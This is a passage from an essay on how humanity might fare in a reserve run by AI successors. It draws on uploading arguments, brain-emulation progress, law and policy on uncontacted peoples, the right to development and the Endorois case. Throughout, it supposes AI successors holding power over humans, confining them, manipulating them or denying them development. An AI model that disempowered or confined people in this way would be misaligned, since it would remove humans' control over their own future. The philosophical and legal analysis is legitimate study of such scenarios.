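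Agar (2011) also argues, in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, that uploading is a bad bet. He calls this argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle, a philosopher who argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding anything. Someone who uploads and destroys their brain dies if Searle is right, and gains a faster and longer life if he is wrong. People who refuse live either way, and can still have enhancements that leave the brain intact. Agar thinks even a 20 percent chance that Searle is right makes uploading irrational.

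That depends on how good the uploaded life would be. If death is worth 0, a moderately enhanced life is worth 1 and an uploaded life is worth *u*, someone who thinks uploading works with probability *p* should do it when

*p* × *u* > 1.

At 80 percent confidence, the uploaded life has to be more than 25 percent better. Agar expects the gain to feel small, because moderate enhancement would already satisfy most of the desires people have now, and biological medicine may give them very long lives before uploading is possible. This is plausible for someone expecting a thousand healthy years, but much less so for someone who is dying, as Agar accepts, or for someone in a small reserve whose energy would last an upload a hundred times longer.

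Agar's bet requires only some doubt about whether the upload would be conscious, not a theory of personal identity. The argument about values doesn't require such a theory either, because a person might survive radical enhancement and still lose everything they cared about.

Both arguments give individuals good reasons to refuse, but not much reason to stop others from going ahead. But Agar also doubts that uploads and unenhanced humans could keep a stable agreement, because the uploads' powers would grow ever faster while the humans' hardly changed. That doubt supports setting aside a protected place for people who refuse, but it doesn't show that humanity should get nothing more.

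### When people leave the reserve

*Sanctuary for Humans* would keep its reserve "for humans and humans only". Under the species rule, everyone who uploads would have to leave. Suppose that 1 percent of the people in a reserve leave each year through enhancement, and that nobody returns or replaces them. After *t* years the fraction remaining is 0.99*ᵗ*, which falls to a half in about 69 years and a tenth in about 229. If the reserve started with eight billion people, the last would leave after roughly 2,270 years.

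The settlement would have to specify what happens to the leavers' part of the human share. The table shows the position after 69 years if each person starts with one unit.

| The leavers' part | Each person who stays has | Each leaver has | Who gains when someone leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes with them | 1 | 1 | Nobody else |
| Stays behind | 2 | 0 | People who stay |
| Passes to successors | 1 | 0 | Successors |

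If people who leave the reserve through enhancement keep their share of it, they can decide based only on whether they want the enhancement. If their share stays with the remaining humans, leaving means giving up an inheritance that doubles every 69 years, so fewer people would probably leave, and those who stayed would gain from driving out their neighbours. If their share passes to the successors, the successors have a reason to make enhancement tempting and life in the reserve dull. Each departure would also shrink the human share, so the people who stayed would soon want to forbid leaving.

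Letting people who leave a fixed reserve take their share with them works badly if births replace them, though it seems the fairest answer. If 1 percent left each year, the population would stay the same while the territory shrank by 1 percent a year, so each person's share would halve every 69 years. This is one reason emigrants today can take their savings abroad but not part of the country's territory.

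Letting each person who left take a smaller share would be a reasonable compromise. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical case, a digital mind uses less than a hundredth of the energy a human uses. If each person who left took a hundredth of a full share, a reserve with a stable population would take about 6,900 years to lose half its resources. Even slight growth in humanity's share could prevent the loss entirely.

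People who leave might also keep ownership of their resources without using them. One reader of *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests that people with no present use for computing power could rent it out until they need it. Another warns that if everyone controls a share, 0.1 percent of people could create something that 95 percent strongly oppose, such as tortured copies of a politician. So if people had a right to take resources away, some laws would still need to apply to them after they left.

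How many people count as leaving depends on the membership rule. Under the descent rule, nobody leaves, however much they change. Under the endorsement rule, people leave only if the others disown them, and an upload could remain a citizen and stay in the same place. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests, in a comment by its author, that the human share could be computing power spread across many worlds. Emigration would then change a person's legal status without requiring them to move.

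### The ban that would make a reserve static

Fixing a reserve's border doesn't keep the people inside it the same. If members may enhance themselves and stay, the reserve could hold uploads and other posthumans within a few generations. If anyone who is enhanced must leave, those who remain will look much like people today, but there may be fewer and fewer of them. Keeping the territory, the population and the way of life all fixed would require a ban on enhancement.

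A ban would therefore make the reserve static in the strong sense, and it is the hardest part to defend. Bostrom thinks a liberal democracy should normally restrict what people do to their own bodies only when they use that freedom to harm others. People persuaded by Agar don't need a ban. Members of traditional communities can generally leave, but a ban without an exit would deny people in the reserve that option.

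The best argument for banning enhancement is Moravec's worry that radically enhanced people might dominate their neighbours. But this justifies limits on dangerous powers, or separate places to live, rather than a ban on better memory or a cure for ageing. A ban would also have to define enhancement, and vaccines, reading glasses and brain implants for Parkinson's disease all improve on what nature provided.

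### Brain mapping and emulation in late 2026

Nobody can upload a human yet, or even a fly. The largest complete wiring map so far is of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) traced 166,691 neurons through the fly's brain and nerve cord. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to produce the images, and checking the computer's tracing took about 44 person-years. Even so, only 40 percent of the detected connections link two neurons that the team had checked. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the map's formal publication in September 2026.

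A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 500,000 times as many. At the same rate, checking a map of one would take more than 20 million person-years, though AI is quickly reducing the work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of mapping a neuron at around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping one person's brain would still cost more than $8 trillion. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

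A wiring map also leaves out information needed to reproduce a working brain. It records how many connections run between neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of simulated flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code was available didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement, and that the fly playing Beat Saber had learned a single track. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that an earlier Eon Systems simulation, with 139,255 neurons, can walk and groom itself but can't form memories. A human upload that couldn't form memories would be a poor candidate for open-ended development.

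### What would show that uploading preserves a person

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only reproduces behaviour, from an emulation, which also reproduces the brain processes that cause it. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

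This suggests a test in which volunteers, before being scanned, write down and seal several hundred private memories that appear in no other record. Researchers would then question both the upload and a model trained only on the volunteer's letters, videos and medical files. If the upload recalled far more than the model, it would have preserved something from the brain itself. Researchers could start with animals, for example by teaching a mouse a maze and seeing whether its emulation knew the way. They would also need to check that emulations could keep learning and that they responded to new situations and drugs as the original would.

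A successful upload would show that the process preserves memory and character, which is most of what psychological theories of identity require, but not that the upload was conscious. Agar points out that if Searle is right, an upload would insist that it was conscious even though it wasn't. Replacing the brain in stages wouldn't settle the question, because the person's mind might be disappearing while the implants took over its functions, much as an electronic assistant might supply every name that someone with Alzheimer's disease forgets. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience, but the implants would produce the same reports whether or not the person was still conscious.

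Chalmers also predicts that hardly anyone will doubt that partly uploaded people are conscious once they have friends and relatives among them who behave normally. Under the endorsement rule, humanity would then probably admit uploads whether or not they felt anything. A better theory of consciousness might eventually show whether that was a mistake.

No experiment seems able to decide between biological and psychological theories of identity, since both predict the same behaviour from DigiDave. People will have to judge for themselves whether they would survive uploading. Successors who wanted to save energy by moving humans into computers would therefore need each person's consent, and should leave enough room for those who refuse.

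## What policies toward isolated peoples show about preserving a group unchanged

Brazil, Peru, India and several other countries protect land where small indigenous groups refuse to join the more powerful society around them and live without regular contact with outsiders. These are the closest real examples of a static reserve. Someone defending such a reserve for humanity could argue that AI successors would only be treating us as we treat these groups. The comparison supports that argument only if the policies are meant to keep the groups as they are.

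### From contact to non-contact

For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian agents looked for isolated peoples, won them over with gifts and tried to absorb them into national life. Many of the people they met soon died. *Povos indígenas isolados no Brasil e a política indigenista*, by Amorim, describes how the government built a highway through Panará land in the early 1970s and contacted the Panará as part of the project. About two-thirds of them died, mostly of diseases brought by the contact. The Tapayuna, contacted a few years earlier, had 44 survivors by 1971.

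In 1987 FUNAI, Brazil's indigenous affairs agency, brought together field agents and anthropologists and stopped treating contact as a way to protect isolated peoples. Sydney Possuelo, one of the agents, had pushed for the change. In Scientific American's *Prime Directive for the Last Americans*, he describes people who fought outsiders with bows and arrows and were begging by the roadside a year after contact.

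Under the new policy, agents work out where a group lives from its paths and abandoned camps, then try to keep everyone else off the land. They first managed this at Massaco, in western Brazil, where an isolated group had set hundreds of traps on roads that loggers used. The agents studied the group's camps without meeting its members, and in the 1990s the government reserved the territory for the group and removed the intruders. FUNAI can still initiate contact, but under its *Sistema de Proteção ao Índio Isolado* it can do so only with groups that could not otherwise survive.

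India follows a similar policy on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. Officials used to bring the Sentinelese coconuts and other gifts, but ended these visits in the 1990s. Indian law forbids outsiders to land, and the islanders also keep people away themselves. In 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed there. Sapiens' *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone* links this policy to the UN's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, whose right to self-determination is now generally taken to include a right to be left alone.

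### How many groups remain

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Brazil's official figures are lower. In 2016 its Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, had 103 reports of isolated groups on file but had confirmed only 26. An older estimate, which includes recently contacted peoples, is about 10,000 people in 200 groups, an average of 50 per group.

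Loggers threaten nearly 65 percent of the groups in Survival International's count, miners more than 40 percent, drug gangs more than 30 percent and agribusiness more than 20 percent. Missionaries are trying to reach more than one group in six. Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, warns that almost half the groups could disappear within ten years if nothing changes.

Isolated peoples are often protected in law but much less in practice. FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, asked for 13.3 million reais to locate and protect them in 2014 and got 2.8 million. It had half of the 30 field posts it needed.

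### Why governments leave them alone

The UN human rights office's guidelines, *Directrices de protección para los pueblos indígenas en aislamiento* (OACNUDH, 2012), rest mainly on self-determination, vulnerability and land. A people may choose isolation as a way of running its own affairs. Its members have little immunity to measles or flu, and know little about how to deal with outsiders who want their timber. They also depend so completely on their land that damaging it endangers their whole way of life.

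These are all reasons to protect people from others, and none requires the protected people to stay the same. A people that has chosen isolation can change its mind. Vaccines and doctors can reduce the danger from disease. Land rights normally include some freedom to decide how to use the land. The guidelines also treat selective contact as an exercise of self-determination, and they include a people's right to define its own model of development. An African human rights commission upheld a related right for Kenya's Endorois people.

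Isolated peoples also change without joining another society. Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023) report in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* that neighbours of one isolated people in the Brazilian state of Acre leave machetes and axes for them. Nobody proposes taking these tools away to keep the group's culture pure.

Some defenders of non-contact do appeal to preservation. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation and Initial Contact in the Americas* (2013) gives cultural diversity as one reason for the policy, on the grounds that the loss of a culture is a loss to everyone. Possuelo asks why we can't do for a unique people what we do for threatened animals. Malik (2011), in *No Contact*, suspects that Brazilian officials see modernity as a disease from which indigenous people need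 protection. That criticism is fair to some of the rhetoric. But the Commission also holds that contact should happen whenever the isolated people initiate it, which would make no sense if the aim were to preserve their culture regardless of what they wanted.

The Commission admits that "voluntary" isolation is a disputed term, since many groups went into hiding after massacres and might have chosen differently if their neighbours had been less dangerous. It argues that others should still respect the decision. People often make important choices under pressure, and overruling them would take away the little control they have left.

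### The Tagaeri and Taromenane judgment

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights first ruled on the rights of isolated peoples in a case about the Tagaeri and Taromenane of Ecuador. In 1999 Ecuador created a zone for them where nobody may ever extract oil or timber, but it did not fix the boundary and add a 10-kilometre buffer until 2007. Oil wells surround the zone. One company argued that it could prospect in a nearby field, despite signs that isolated people lived there, because the field was outside both the zone and the buffer.

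The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025) summarizes the judgment, which the court made public in March 2025. The court found that Ecuador had violated the peoples' rights to property, self-determination, health and life, among others. It accepted that a protected zone with a buffer can be an effective safeguard, but found that Ecuador had failed to keep intruders out. Ecuador also needed a way to find out whether the zone should grow, because the people inside move around.

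Ecuador was also responsible for deaths in a 2013 attack that its own agents hadn't carried out, because it knew the danger was imminent and did too little. EHN's *Ecuador must expand protections for isolated Indigenous groups after court ruling* quotes the court as saying non-contact "doesn't mean abandoning this population to its fate." According to Inside Climate News' *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples’ Rights Strikes at Oil Industry*, the court ordered Ecuador to ensure that no new or renewed oil operation affects the isolated groups.

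### The dispute over controlled contact

In a June 2015 *Science* editorial, *Protecting isolated tribes*, the anthropologists Walker and Hill argued that governments should stop leaving isolated peoples alone, because loggers and miners would reach them sooner or later and a planned meeting would be safer than an accidental one. ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* lists the conditions for such a meeting, including doctors, interpreters, enough food and supplies, and a team ready to stay for at least a year.

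Their best evidence is medical. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people between 1875 and 2008. On average, an epidemic killed a quarter of the population within a year, but the death rate fell steadily over time. The paper's model estimates a rate of 24 percent for a contact in 1963 and 10 percent for one in 2015. Good care can lower it further. When outsiders contacted an Aché band in Paraguay in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists treated pneumonia with antibiotics and fed the sick, and only one person in 25 died.

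Other evidence suggested that isolation wasn't working. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, used satellite images to measure the gardens of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. Only one group, of about 400 people, was large and growing. The others each had fewer than 120 people and showed no sizable growth. The study recommends contact only where a group isn't growing and a well-organized team is available, so it doesn't recommend contacting the one growing group.

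Critics doubted that any government would do the job properly. The journalist David Hill (2015), in *Scientists Must Let World's Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions*, points out that almost half of Peru's Nahua people died after contact in the 1980s, although the editorial had used them as an example of peaceful contact. Kim Hill, the editorial's co-author, was there soon after contact and blames a break in care, since dozens died within weeks of the missionaries going on leave. His explanation supports the critics, because if people die when care stops, contact is safe only with a commitment lasting years, and FUNAI was getting about a fifth of the money it asked for.

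David Hill also disputes that accidental contact is the main danger. Of the five most recent lasting contacts with new groups in Peru, only one may have begun by accident. Missionaries, loggers or oil and gas interests had worked to bring about the other four. Governments can prevent many planned contacts by refusing permits, which is much easier than catching smugglers in the forest.

Indigenous organizations across South America called the proposal "dangerous and illegal", according to Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*. Time reported that 18 experts signed a FUNAI letter rejecting the proposal.

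Walker and Hill thought that isolated people would probably choose contact if they knew it wouldn't lead to massacre or slavery. The 2016 study reports that people interviewed after contact all agreed that fear was the main reason for isolation, and that isolated people want steel tools and new ideas. But an Awá man quoted by Survival International remembers a good life in the forest and would tell uncontacted Awá that the outside has nothing for them. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* objects that nobody could give "full information" about the modern economy to people who have never worn a T-shirt.

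Later evidence partly supports non-contact. Walker and colleagues used satellite images to estimate in 2023 that the largest isolated people, in Acre, had 500 to 1,000 members. The area the group cleared each year had grown by about 17 percent a year since 2015. The population can't have grown that fast, and steel axes may explain much of the increase, but the group seems to be thriving. The researchers see "tentative empirical support" for leaving such groups alone. They are much more worried about small groups, including one village that has shown no sign of itself in satellite images for five years.

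The best policy therefore probably depends on the group. A large group with secure land has little to gain from contact that might kill a tenth of its members, while a group of thirty people surrounded by gold miners may not last long with or without contact. But neither side wants to turn away isolated people who ask for contact, and they disagree only about whether outsiders should initiate it.

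### Why cultures aren't like species

Possuelo's comparison with threatened animals has a well-known philosophical reply. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor had defended laws meant to ensure that future generations in Quebec would keep speaking French. In "Struggles for Recognition in the Democratic Constitutional State" (1994), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that nobody can conserve a culture the way they conserve a species. Rangers can save the rhinoceros without its agreement, but a culture survives only if each generation finds it worth continuing. The state can give people the chance to continue their culture, but guaranteeing that they will would take away their freedom to reject it.

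Jeremy Waldron's "Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative" (1992) adds that a culture usually has no fixed form to preserve. Cultures have always borrowed from one another, merged and sometimes died out. People who set out to preserve one tend to pick a favourite moment in its history and insist that it last. Waldron also argues that people can live well by combining ideas and customs from many places, so they don't need a single intact culture.

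Waldron's argument is less persuasive for the Sentinelese, who might die of flu before they could adopt anything from other cultures. Nor does it justify forcing contact on them. Waldron and Habermas both object to outsiders, or a group's own leaders, deciding that a way of life must continue whatever its members come to think. A people that stays isolated because it wants to meets Habermas's standard, since its members are free to decide whether to continue their way of life.

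The objection applies fully to a static reserve for humanity. Successors who froze human life in 2026 would be treating a society that had used smartphones for less than twenty years as the human way of life.

### Children who never chose

A group that chooses isolation also makes that choice for its children. The Ecuador case involved two sisters, aged about six and two, whom attackers abducted in 2013. The state allowed the girls to be separated and at first left them with the people who had attacked their community. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights criticized this, and also found that officials had made decisions about the girls' lives without considering their opinions. So a child from an isolated people is entitled to have her own opinions considered, separately from the group's.

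The US Supreme Court faced a less violent version of the problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three Amish families, whose communities avoid much modern technology, refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until age 16. The court sided with the parents on grounds of religious freedom. It reasoned that high school would expose teenagers to values that threatened the Amish way of life, and that Amish children already learned the farming and household skills they would need.

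Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had considered the parents' wishes but not the children's. Only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she agreed with her parents, so Douglas accepted the result in her case but not in the other two. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with Amish tradition to do it. The majority replied that the case concerned the prosecution of the parents, and that nobody had shown that the children disagreed with them.

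Douglas's worry is serious even though Amish adults can leave, because someone with eight years of schooling may find it hard to use that freedom. But an Amish woman who leaves at 20 can enrol in a class, get a job and vote, because American society will accept her. A child who grew up in a static reserve and wanted to be an astronaut might have every qualification and still have no outside society to join.

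### Who can open the door

Isolated peoples sometimes initiate contact themselves. *Some Isolated Tribes in the Amazon Are Initiating Contact* (Wallace, 2015) describes members of Peru's Mashco-Piro people who appeared on riverbanks and shouted across the water for machetes and bananas. Peru kept its general no-contact policy but made an exception for them. José Carlos Meirelles, who spent decades protecting isolated groups in Brazil, asked what else officials could do: "tie them up, put them on a plane, and drop them back"? He thought officials should welcome such people, look after their health, secure their land and give them time to adjust.

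The table compares that policy with a static reserve that also confines humans, as some versions would.

| | Isolated peoples | Humans in a static reserve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the boundary restricts | Mainly outsiders | Humans |
| Who can end the separation | The people inside | Successors |
| What the people inside know | That outsiders exist, often from violent encounters | That successors exist, and much of what they can do |
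| Main dangers of contact | Disease, violence and loss of land | Manipulation and dependence |
| Whether the territory can grow | Yes, if the people need more | No |

The most important difference is who can end the separation. If the Peruvian army turned the Mashco-Piro back from the riverbank and confiscated their machetes, their situation would be much like that of humans in a static reserve. Hardly anyone on either side of the 2015 dispute would defend such a policy.

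The two cases also differ in how safely outsiders can share what they know. An isolated people may not know that outsiders have antibiotics, but going to tell them could start an epidemic. Successors could describe their medicine to humans by radio without infecting anyone. They could still do harm by being too persuasive, which is a reason to answer questions rather than recruit, but that risk doesn't justify refusing entry to someone who has thought it over and still wants to come.

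The right to refuse contact does carry over. People who want to live as their grandparents did should be able to, even if successors are sure that another way of life would make them happier. The buffer zone also carries over, since outsiders can do damage without crossing the border. An oil company can pollute a river upstream of a reserve, and successors who built too many solar collectors around the Sun could leave Earth in the dark.

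The court's finding about the 2013 attack also applies to AI successors. Those who left humans alone would still have to put real resources into protecting them from successors who didn't.

The land rights of isolated peoples apply only partly to humanity's case. Isolated peoples have a strong claim to the forests where they and their ancestors have lived, and humans have a similar claim to Earth, but neither claim extends to places where the people have never been. Still, protecting what a group already has is different from forbidding it to acquire more. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* reports that surviving Amazonian peoples have typically grown by about 4 percent a year after contact, a rate that would double their numbers in about 18 years. Walker and colleagues call it vital that isolated groups have enough protected habitat to keep growing.

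A reserve for humans would also need a rule for emergencies. FUNAI sometimes has to decide whether an isolated group is dying out and needs help, because nobody can safely contact the group to ask. Successors who thought that humans were declining could ask them, so they would have no excuse for guessing. If some people wanted help and others didn't, the successors could help only those who said yes.

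## The right to development in international law as a model

The law on isolated peoples mostly protects groups that want to be left alone. People who wanted their lives to keep improving would need a different kind of right. The closest one in international law is the right to development, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986).

### A direction as well as a level

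Under the *Declaration on the Right to Development*, every person and all peoples are entitled to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. A population that AI successors kept rich but idle would enjoy development without taking part in it or contributing to it. States owe the right mainly to their own people, but they also have a duty to cooperate with one another, and the Declaration calls for sustained action to help poorer countries develop faster. According to the United Nations' history of the Declaration, 146 states voted for it, the United States voted against it, and eight countries abstained, including Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany.

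The preamble to the Declaration on the Right to Development gives the aim of development as "the constant improvement of the well-being of the entire population". Similarly, Article 11 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), a binding treaty with more than 170 parties, recognizes a right to adequate food, clothing and housing, and to "the continuous improvement of living conditions". Article 15 recognizes a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires governments to respect the freedom that research needs. AI successors that gave people excellent medicine but closed human laboratories would provide those benefits without respecting that freedom.

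A reserve that froze how people live would conflict with these texts from the first day. If it fixed only their resources, conditions could keep improving until the gains from efficiency ran out. Whether anyone would then be in breach depends on who owes the duty, because the Covenant requires each government to do as much as its available resources allow. A human government inside the reserve could truthfully say it had nothing left to give, but successors with billions of galaxies could not.

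Even if the right to development has an endpoint, that endpoint can move. A defender of the static reserve might reasonably reply that the drafters were thinking of poverty. The Declaration describes development in which people can fully realize all their human rights, which suggests an endpoint, and nobody in 1986 thought the world owed endless growth to a country as rich as Switzerland. But Article 12 of the Covenant recognizes a right to the highest *attainable* standard of health. If successors learned how to stop ageing, the attainable standard would rise, and care that had been good enough the year before would no longer be.

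### The Endorois case

The best-known ruling on the right to development concerns the Endorois, a community of about 60,000 who had herded cattle for centuries around Lake Bogoria in Kenya's Rift Valley. The government made the area a game reserve in 1973 and then evicted them. By the Endorois' account, wildlife officials promised 400 families fertile land, a quarter of the reserve's tourist revenue and 85 percent of its jobs. Officials later spoke of paying 3,150 Kenyan shillings per family, about $200 at 1986 exchange rates. Only 170 families received any money. Kenya's High Court dismissed the community's claim in 2002, holding that these payments had met any duty the authorities owed.

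The Endorois then went to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the African Charter, a binding treaty that gives all peoples a right to development. Kenya argued that a community should not look after itself at everyone else's expense. It added that elected councillors represented the Endorois, that the councils spent the reserve's revenue on local projects, and that the government was providing free primary schooling. AI successors could similarly defend a static reserve by pointing to the greater good, a few human seats on a council and excellent public services.

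In *Centre for Minority Rights Development v. Kenya* (2009), the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights rejected Kenya's defence. It held that development has to be acceptable both in how it happens and in what it achieves, so a government that fails on either count violates the right to development. The African Union endorsed the decision in 2010.

The Commission's reasoning about choice drew on Arjun Sengupta, an Indian economist and former UN independent expert on the right to development. Sengupta had written that a state does not develop people simply by giving them houses, because they must also be able to choose where to live. The evictions took that choice away from the Endorois. The Commission added that giving them food aid was not enough, because their "capabilities and choices" had to improve. This part of the ruling bears most directly on a comfortable reserve with a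 permanent ceiling on development.

On participation, the Commission found that officials had presented the game reserve as already decided. The community's representatives could not read the documents, and the authorities had refused to register its representative body. Many Endorois believed they would be able to return, and some families did not leave until 1986. The Commission made the stronger party responsible for explaining. It also held that Kenya needed the community's free, prior and informed consent to any project that would have a major impact on its territory.

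The Endorois were left on semi-arid land, cut off from the fresh water around the lake and the salt licks that kept their cattle healthy, and elders commonly reported losing more than half their animals. The Commission found them entitled to a fair share of what the reserve earned. It also found that Kenya had to consult them about ruby mining on their land and share the proceeds with them. Although the Endorois had never used rubies, mining could foul the water they depended on.

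The Commission recommended that Kenya return the land, open the lake to the community, and pay compensation and royalties. Kenya has done very little of this. According to WITNESS's *Report on the Impact of Non-Implementation of the African Commission's Endorois Decision*, Kenya has fully carried out only the recommendation to register the representative body. The Brief reports that a government task force set up in 2014 visited the community once, without proper notice, and that nobody has reported what it achieved.

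The Ogiek, another Kenyan people, took a similar case to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose judgments are binding. Indigenous Peoples Rights International's *They won in court, but are still being evicted* reports that the court found Kenya had violated the Ogiek's right to development, and rejected conservation of the Mau Forest as an excuse for expelling them. In December 2025 the court found that Kenya had still not complied (African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, 2025).

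### Some rights improve and none gets worse

Sengupta's "On the Theory and Practice of the Right to Development" (2002) offers a more exact definition. On this account people have a right to a *process* of development, not to some finished state. Suppose *Rᵢ* measures how fully people enjoy a particular human right *i*. A change counts as development if

Δ*Rᵢ* ≥ 0 for every right, and Δ*Rᵢ* > 0 for at least one.

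Sengupta also includes economic growth among the things that should improve, because a government can rarely keep improving health, schooling and housing at the same time without more resources.

Sengupta's test resembles the one economists use for changes that help some people and harm nobody. The efficiency argument, by contrast, depends only on the total of all gains and losses. Under Sengupta's test, successors could not make up for taking away a freedom by providing more pleasure. The table applies this test to four policies that successors might adopt, leaving growth aside.

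| Policy | What improves | What gets worse | Development? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze human resources, technology and customs | Nothing | Perhaps nothing | No |
| Cure ageing but forbid human research | Health | Scientific freedom | No |
| Fix the energy supply but share all knowledge | Health, housing and education | Nothing | Yes, until efficiency gains run out |
| Cure one minor disease each century | Health | Nothing | Yes |

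The last row is a problem for the definition. Because the definition sets no minimum speed, very stingy successors could satisfy it forever. Adding the Covenant's rule about available resources would fix this, since successors could plainly provide more than one cure a century.

The definition is also too strict. A quarantine protects health by restricting movement, and most people think a government may sometimes impose one. Human rights law generally allows such restrictions when they are necessary and proportionate. Humans would need that exception to be narrow, because AI successors could use a broad one to justify almost any ban on dangerous technology.

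### Who owes what to whom

The political scientist Jack Donnelly argued in "In Search of the Unicorn" (1985), a year before the Declaration, that the right to development had no sound legal basis and that its supporters could not say who held it or who owed it. They named individuals, peoples and states as the holders, and placed the duty on governments, rich countries or the international community. If everyone owes development to everyone, it is hard to say who has done wrong when it fails to happen.

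The legal scholar Kamga credits the Endorois case with clarifying who benefits from the right to development and the state's role as the main duty-bearer. Wicomb and Smith (2011) think the African Commission has turned peoples' rights from rhetoric into legal claims. But the parties in the Endorois case were unusually easy to identify, since one government's decision had harmed one distinct community. A poor country that wants help from rich countries in general has no equally obvious defendant.

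Humans could face either situation. A single successor authority governing the Solar System would be in much the same position as Kenya. If there were thousands of independent successors, each could say that helping humans was somebody else's job.

The Declaration also has little legal force, because General Assembly declarations are not binding by themselves. Its supporters want a treaty. The diplomat Zamir Akram, who chaired the UN's working group on the right, submitted a *Draft international covenant on the right to development* (Akram, 2023), which the Human Rights Council sent to the General Assembly. In 2025 the chair of the UN's expert body on the right noted that governments were negotiating the text in New York, according to GCHRAGD's *Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025). There was still no treaty in September 2026, when diplomats marked the Declaration's fortieth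 anniversary. Zhang's *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development* (2026) reports that China's representative called for further work on one.

Opposition has grown as the proposal has become more concrete. Third World Network reports that a November 2024 resolution, which took note of the plan for a covenant, passed in committee by 129 votes to 25 with 30 abstentions. Of the states that voted or abstained, 70 percent supported it, compared with 94 percent for the Declaration in 1986. The resolution also covered other matters, so states that voted against it may have done so for reasons other than the covenant.

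Rich countries have long worried that poorer ones would use the right to development to demand aid, debt relief and technology without limit. The worry has some basis in the right's history. Whelan (2014) quotes an early speech in its favour that called for "a new system" of relations between nations and dismissed talk of equality and solidarity as empty until economic relations changed.

Successors could raise the same objection to a human claim to constant improvement, and a fixed proportion would answer it. Since 1970 the UN has asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, an amount that grows with the donor's economy but always remains a small share of it. The same proportion of the reachable universe would be about 28 million galaxies. The target is a discouraging precedent for generosity, though, because in recent decades rich countries have on average given about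 half of it or less.

### A human claim on successors

A human claim modelled on this right would first require successors not to obstruct human development. They could not remove people from their land, ban human research or withdraw a treatment that people relied on. Successors would give up almost nothing by complying, except where they and humans wanted the same matter and energy.

Humans would also have a say in decisions that affected them. The Endorois ruling suggests a sensible way to limit this. Successors would need human consent for major projects on human territory, such as mining deep under a city, even if humans had never wanted the metal, but not for rearranging a distant galaxy. Making the consent informed would be harder. Kenyan officials could have read their documents aloud to the Endorois and explained them, but some of the successors' plans might be beyond any human's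 understanding. In those cases humans might need advisers who were as capable as the successors and had no stake in the outcome.

It is less clear whether humans could also demand help. Scientific knowledge would be the easiest help to claim, because successors would lose nothing by sharing a cure and Article 15 already recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of science. A claim to a growing supply of energy looks more like a claim to foreign aid, the part of the right to development that states have resisted for forty years.

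Humans wrote this law for one another. Successors would not have signed the Covenant or the African Charter, and human rights are usually said to belong to people simply because they are human, which gives a machine no obvious reason to respect them. Power over people's lives might be a better basis for the duty. The African Commission held Kenya responsible for creating conditions in which the Endorois could develop, and a government has that responsibility because it holds such power. Successors would have far more power over humans than Kenya had over the Endorois.

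Another difficulty is that successors might also be persons, and could then claim constant improvement for themselves. The Declaration has no formula for dividing a star between two populations that both want to keep developing. The Endorois case didn't require one, because the herders believed their cattle and the game reserve could share the land.

The right to development also offers very little guidance on expansion. The Declaration affirms that peoples have full sovereignty over their own natural wealth, but development has never entitled a country to more territory, and a separate body of law governs who may take resources in space. Singapore became one of the world's richest countries on a few hundred square kilometres of land, but it imports more than 90 percent of its food and nearly all its energy. People in a static reserve could not do that, since a fixed share of energy rules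 out buying more. Successors who cited Singapore as proof that humans can do without expanding into space would at least have to let humans trade.

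## Whether people now may bind their descendants

Humans might agree to a static reserve rather than have one forced on them. The Endorois complained that Kenya never obtained their consent, and AI successors with a signed agreement could not face quite the same complaint. But a permanent settlement would also bind everyone born later, and its signers could consent only for themselves.

### Nineteen years

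Thomas Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* that no generation has the right to bind the next. He started from the principle "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and keep what it produces but don't own it outright. If people could leave debts on their land after they died, he reasoned, they could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead.

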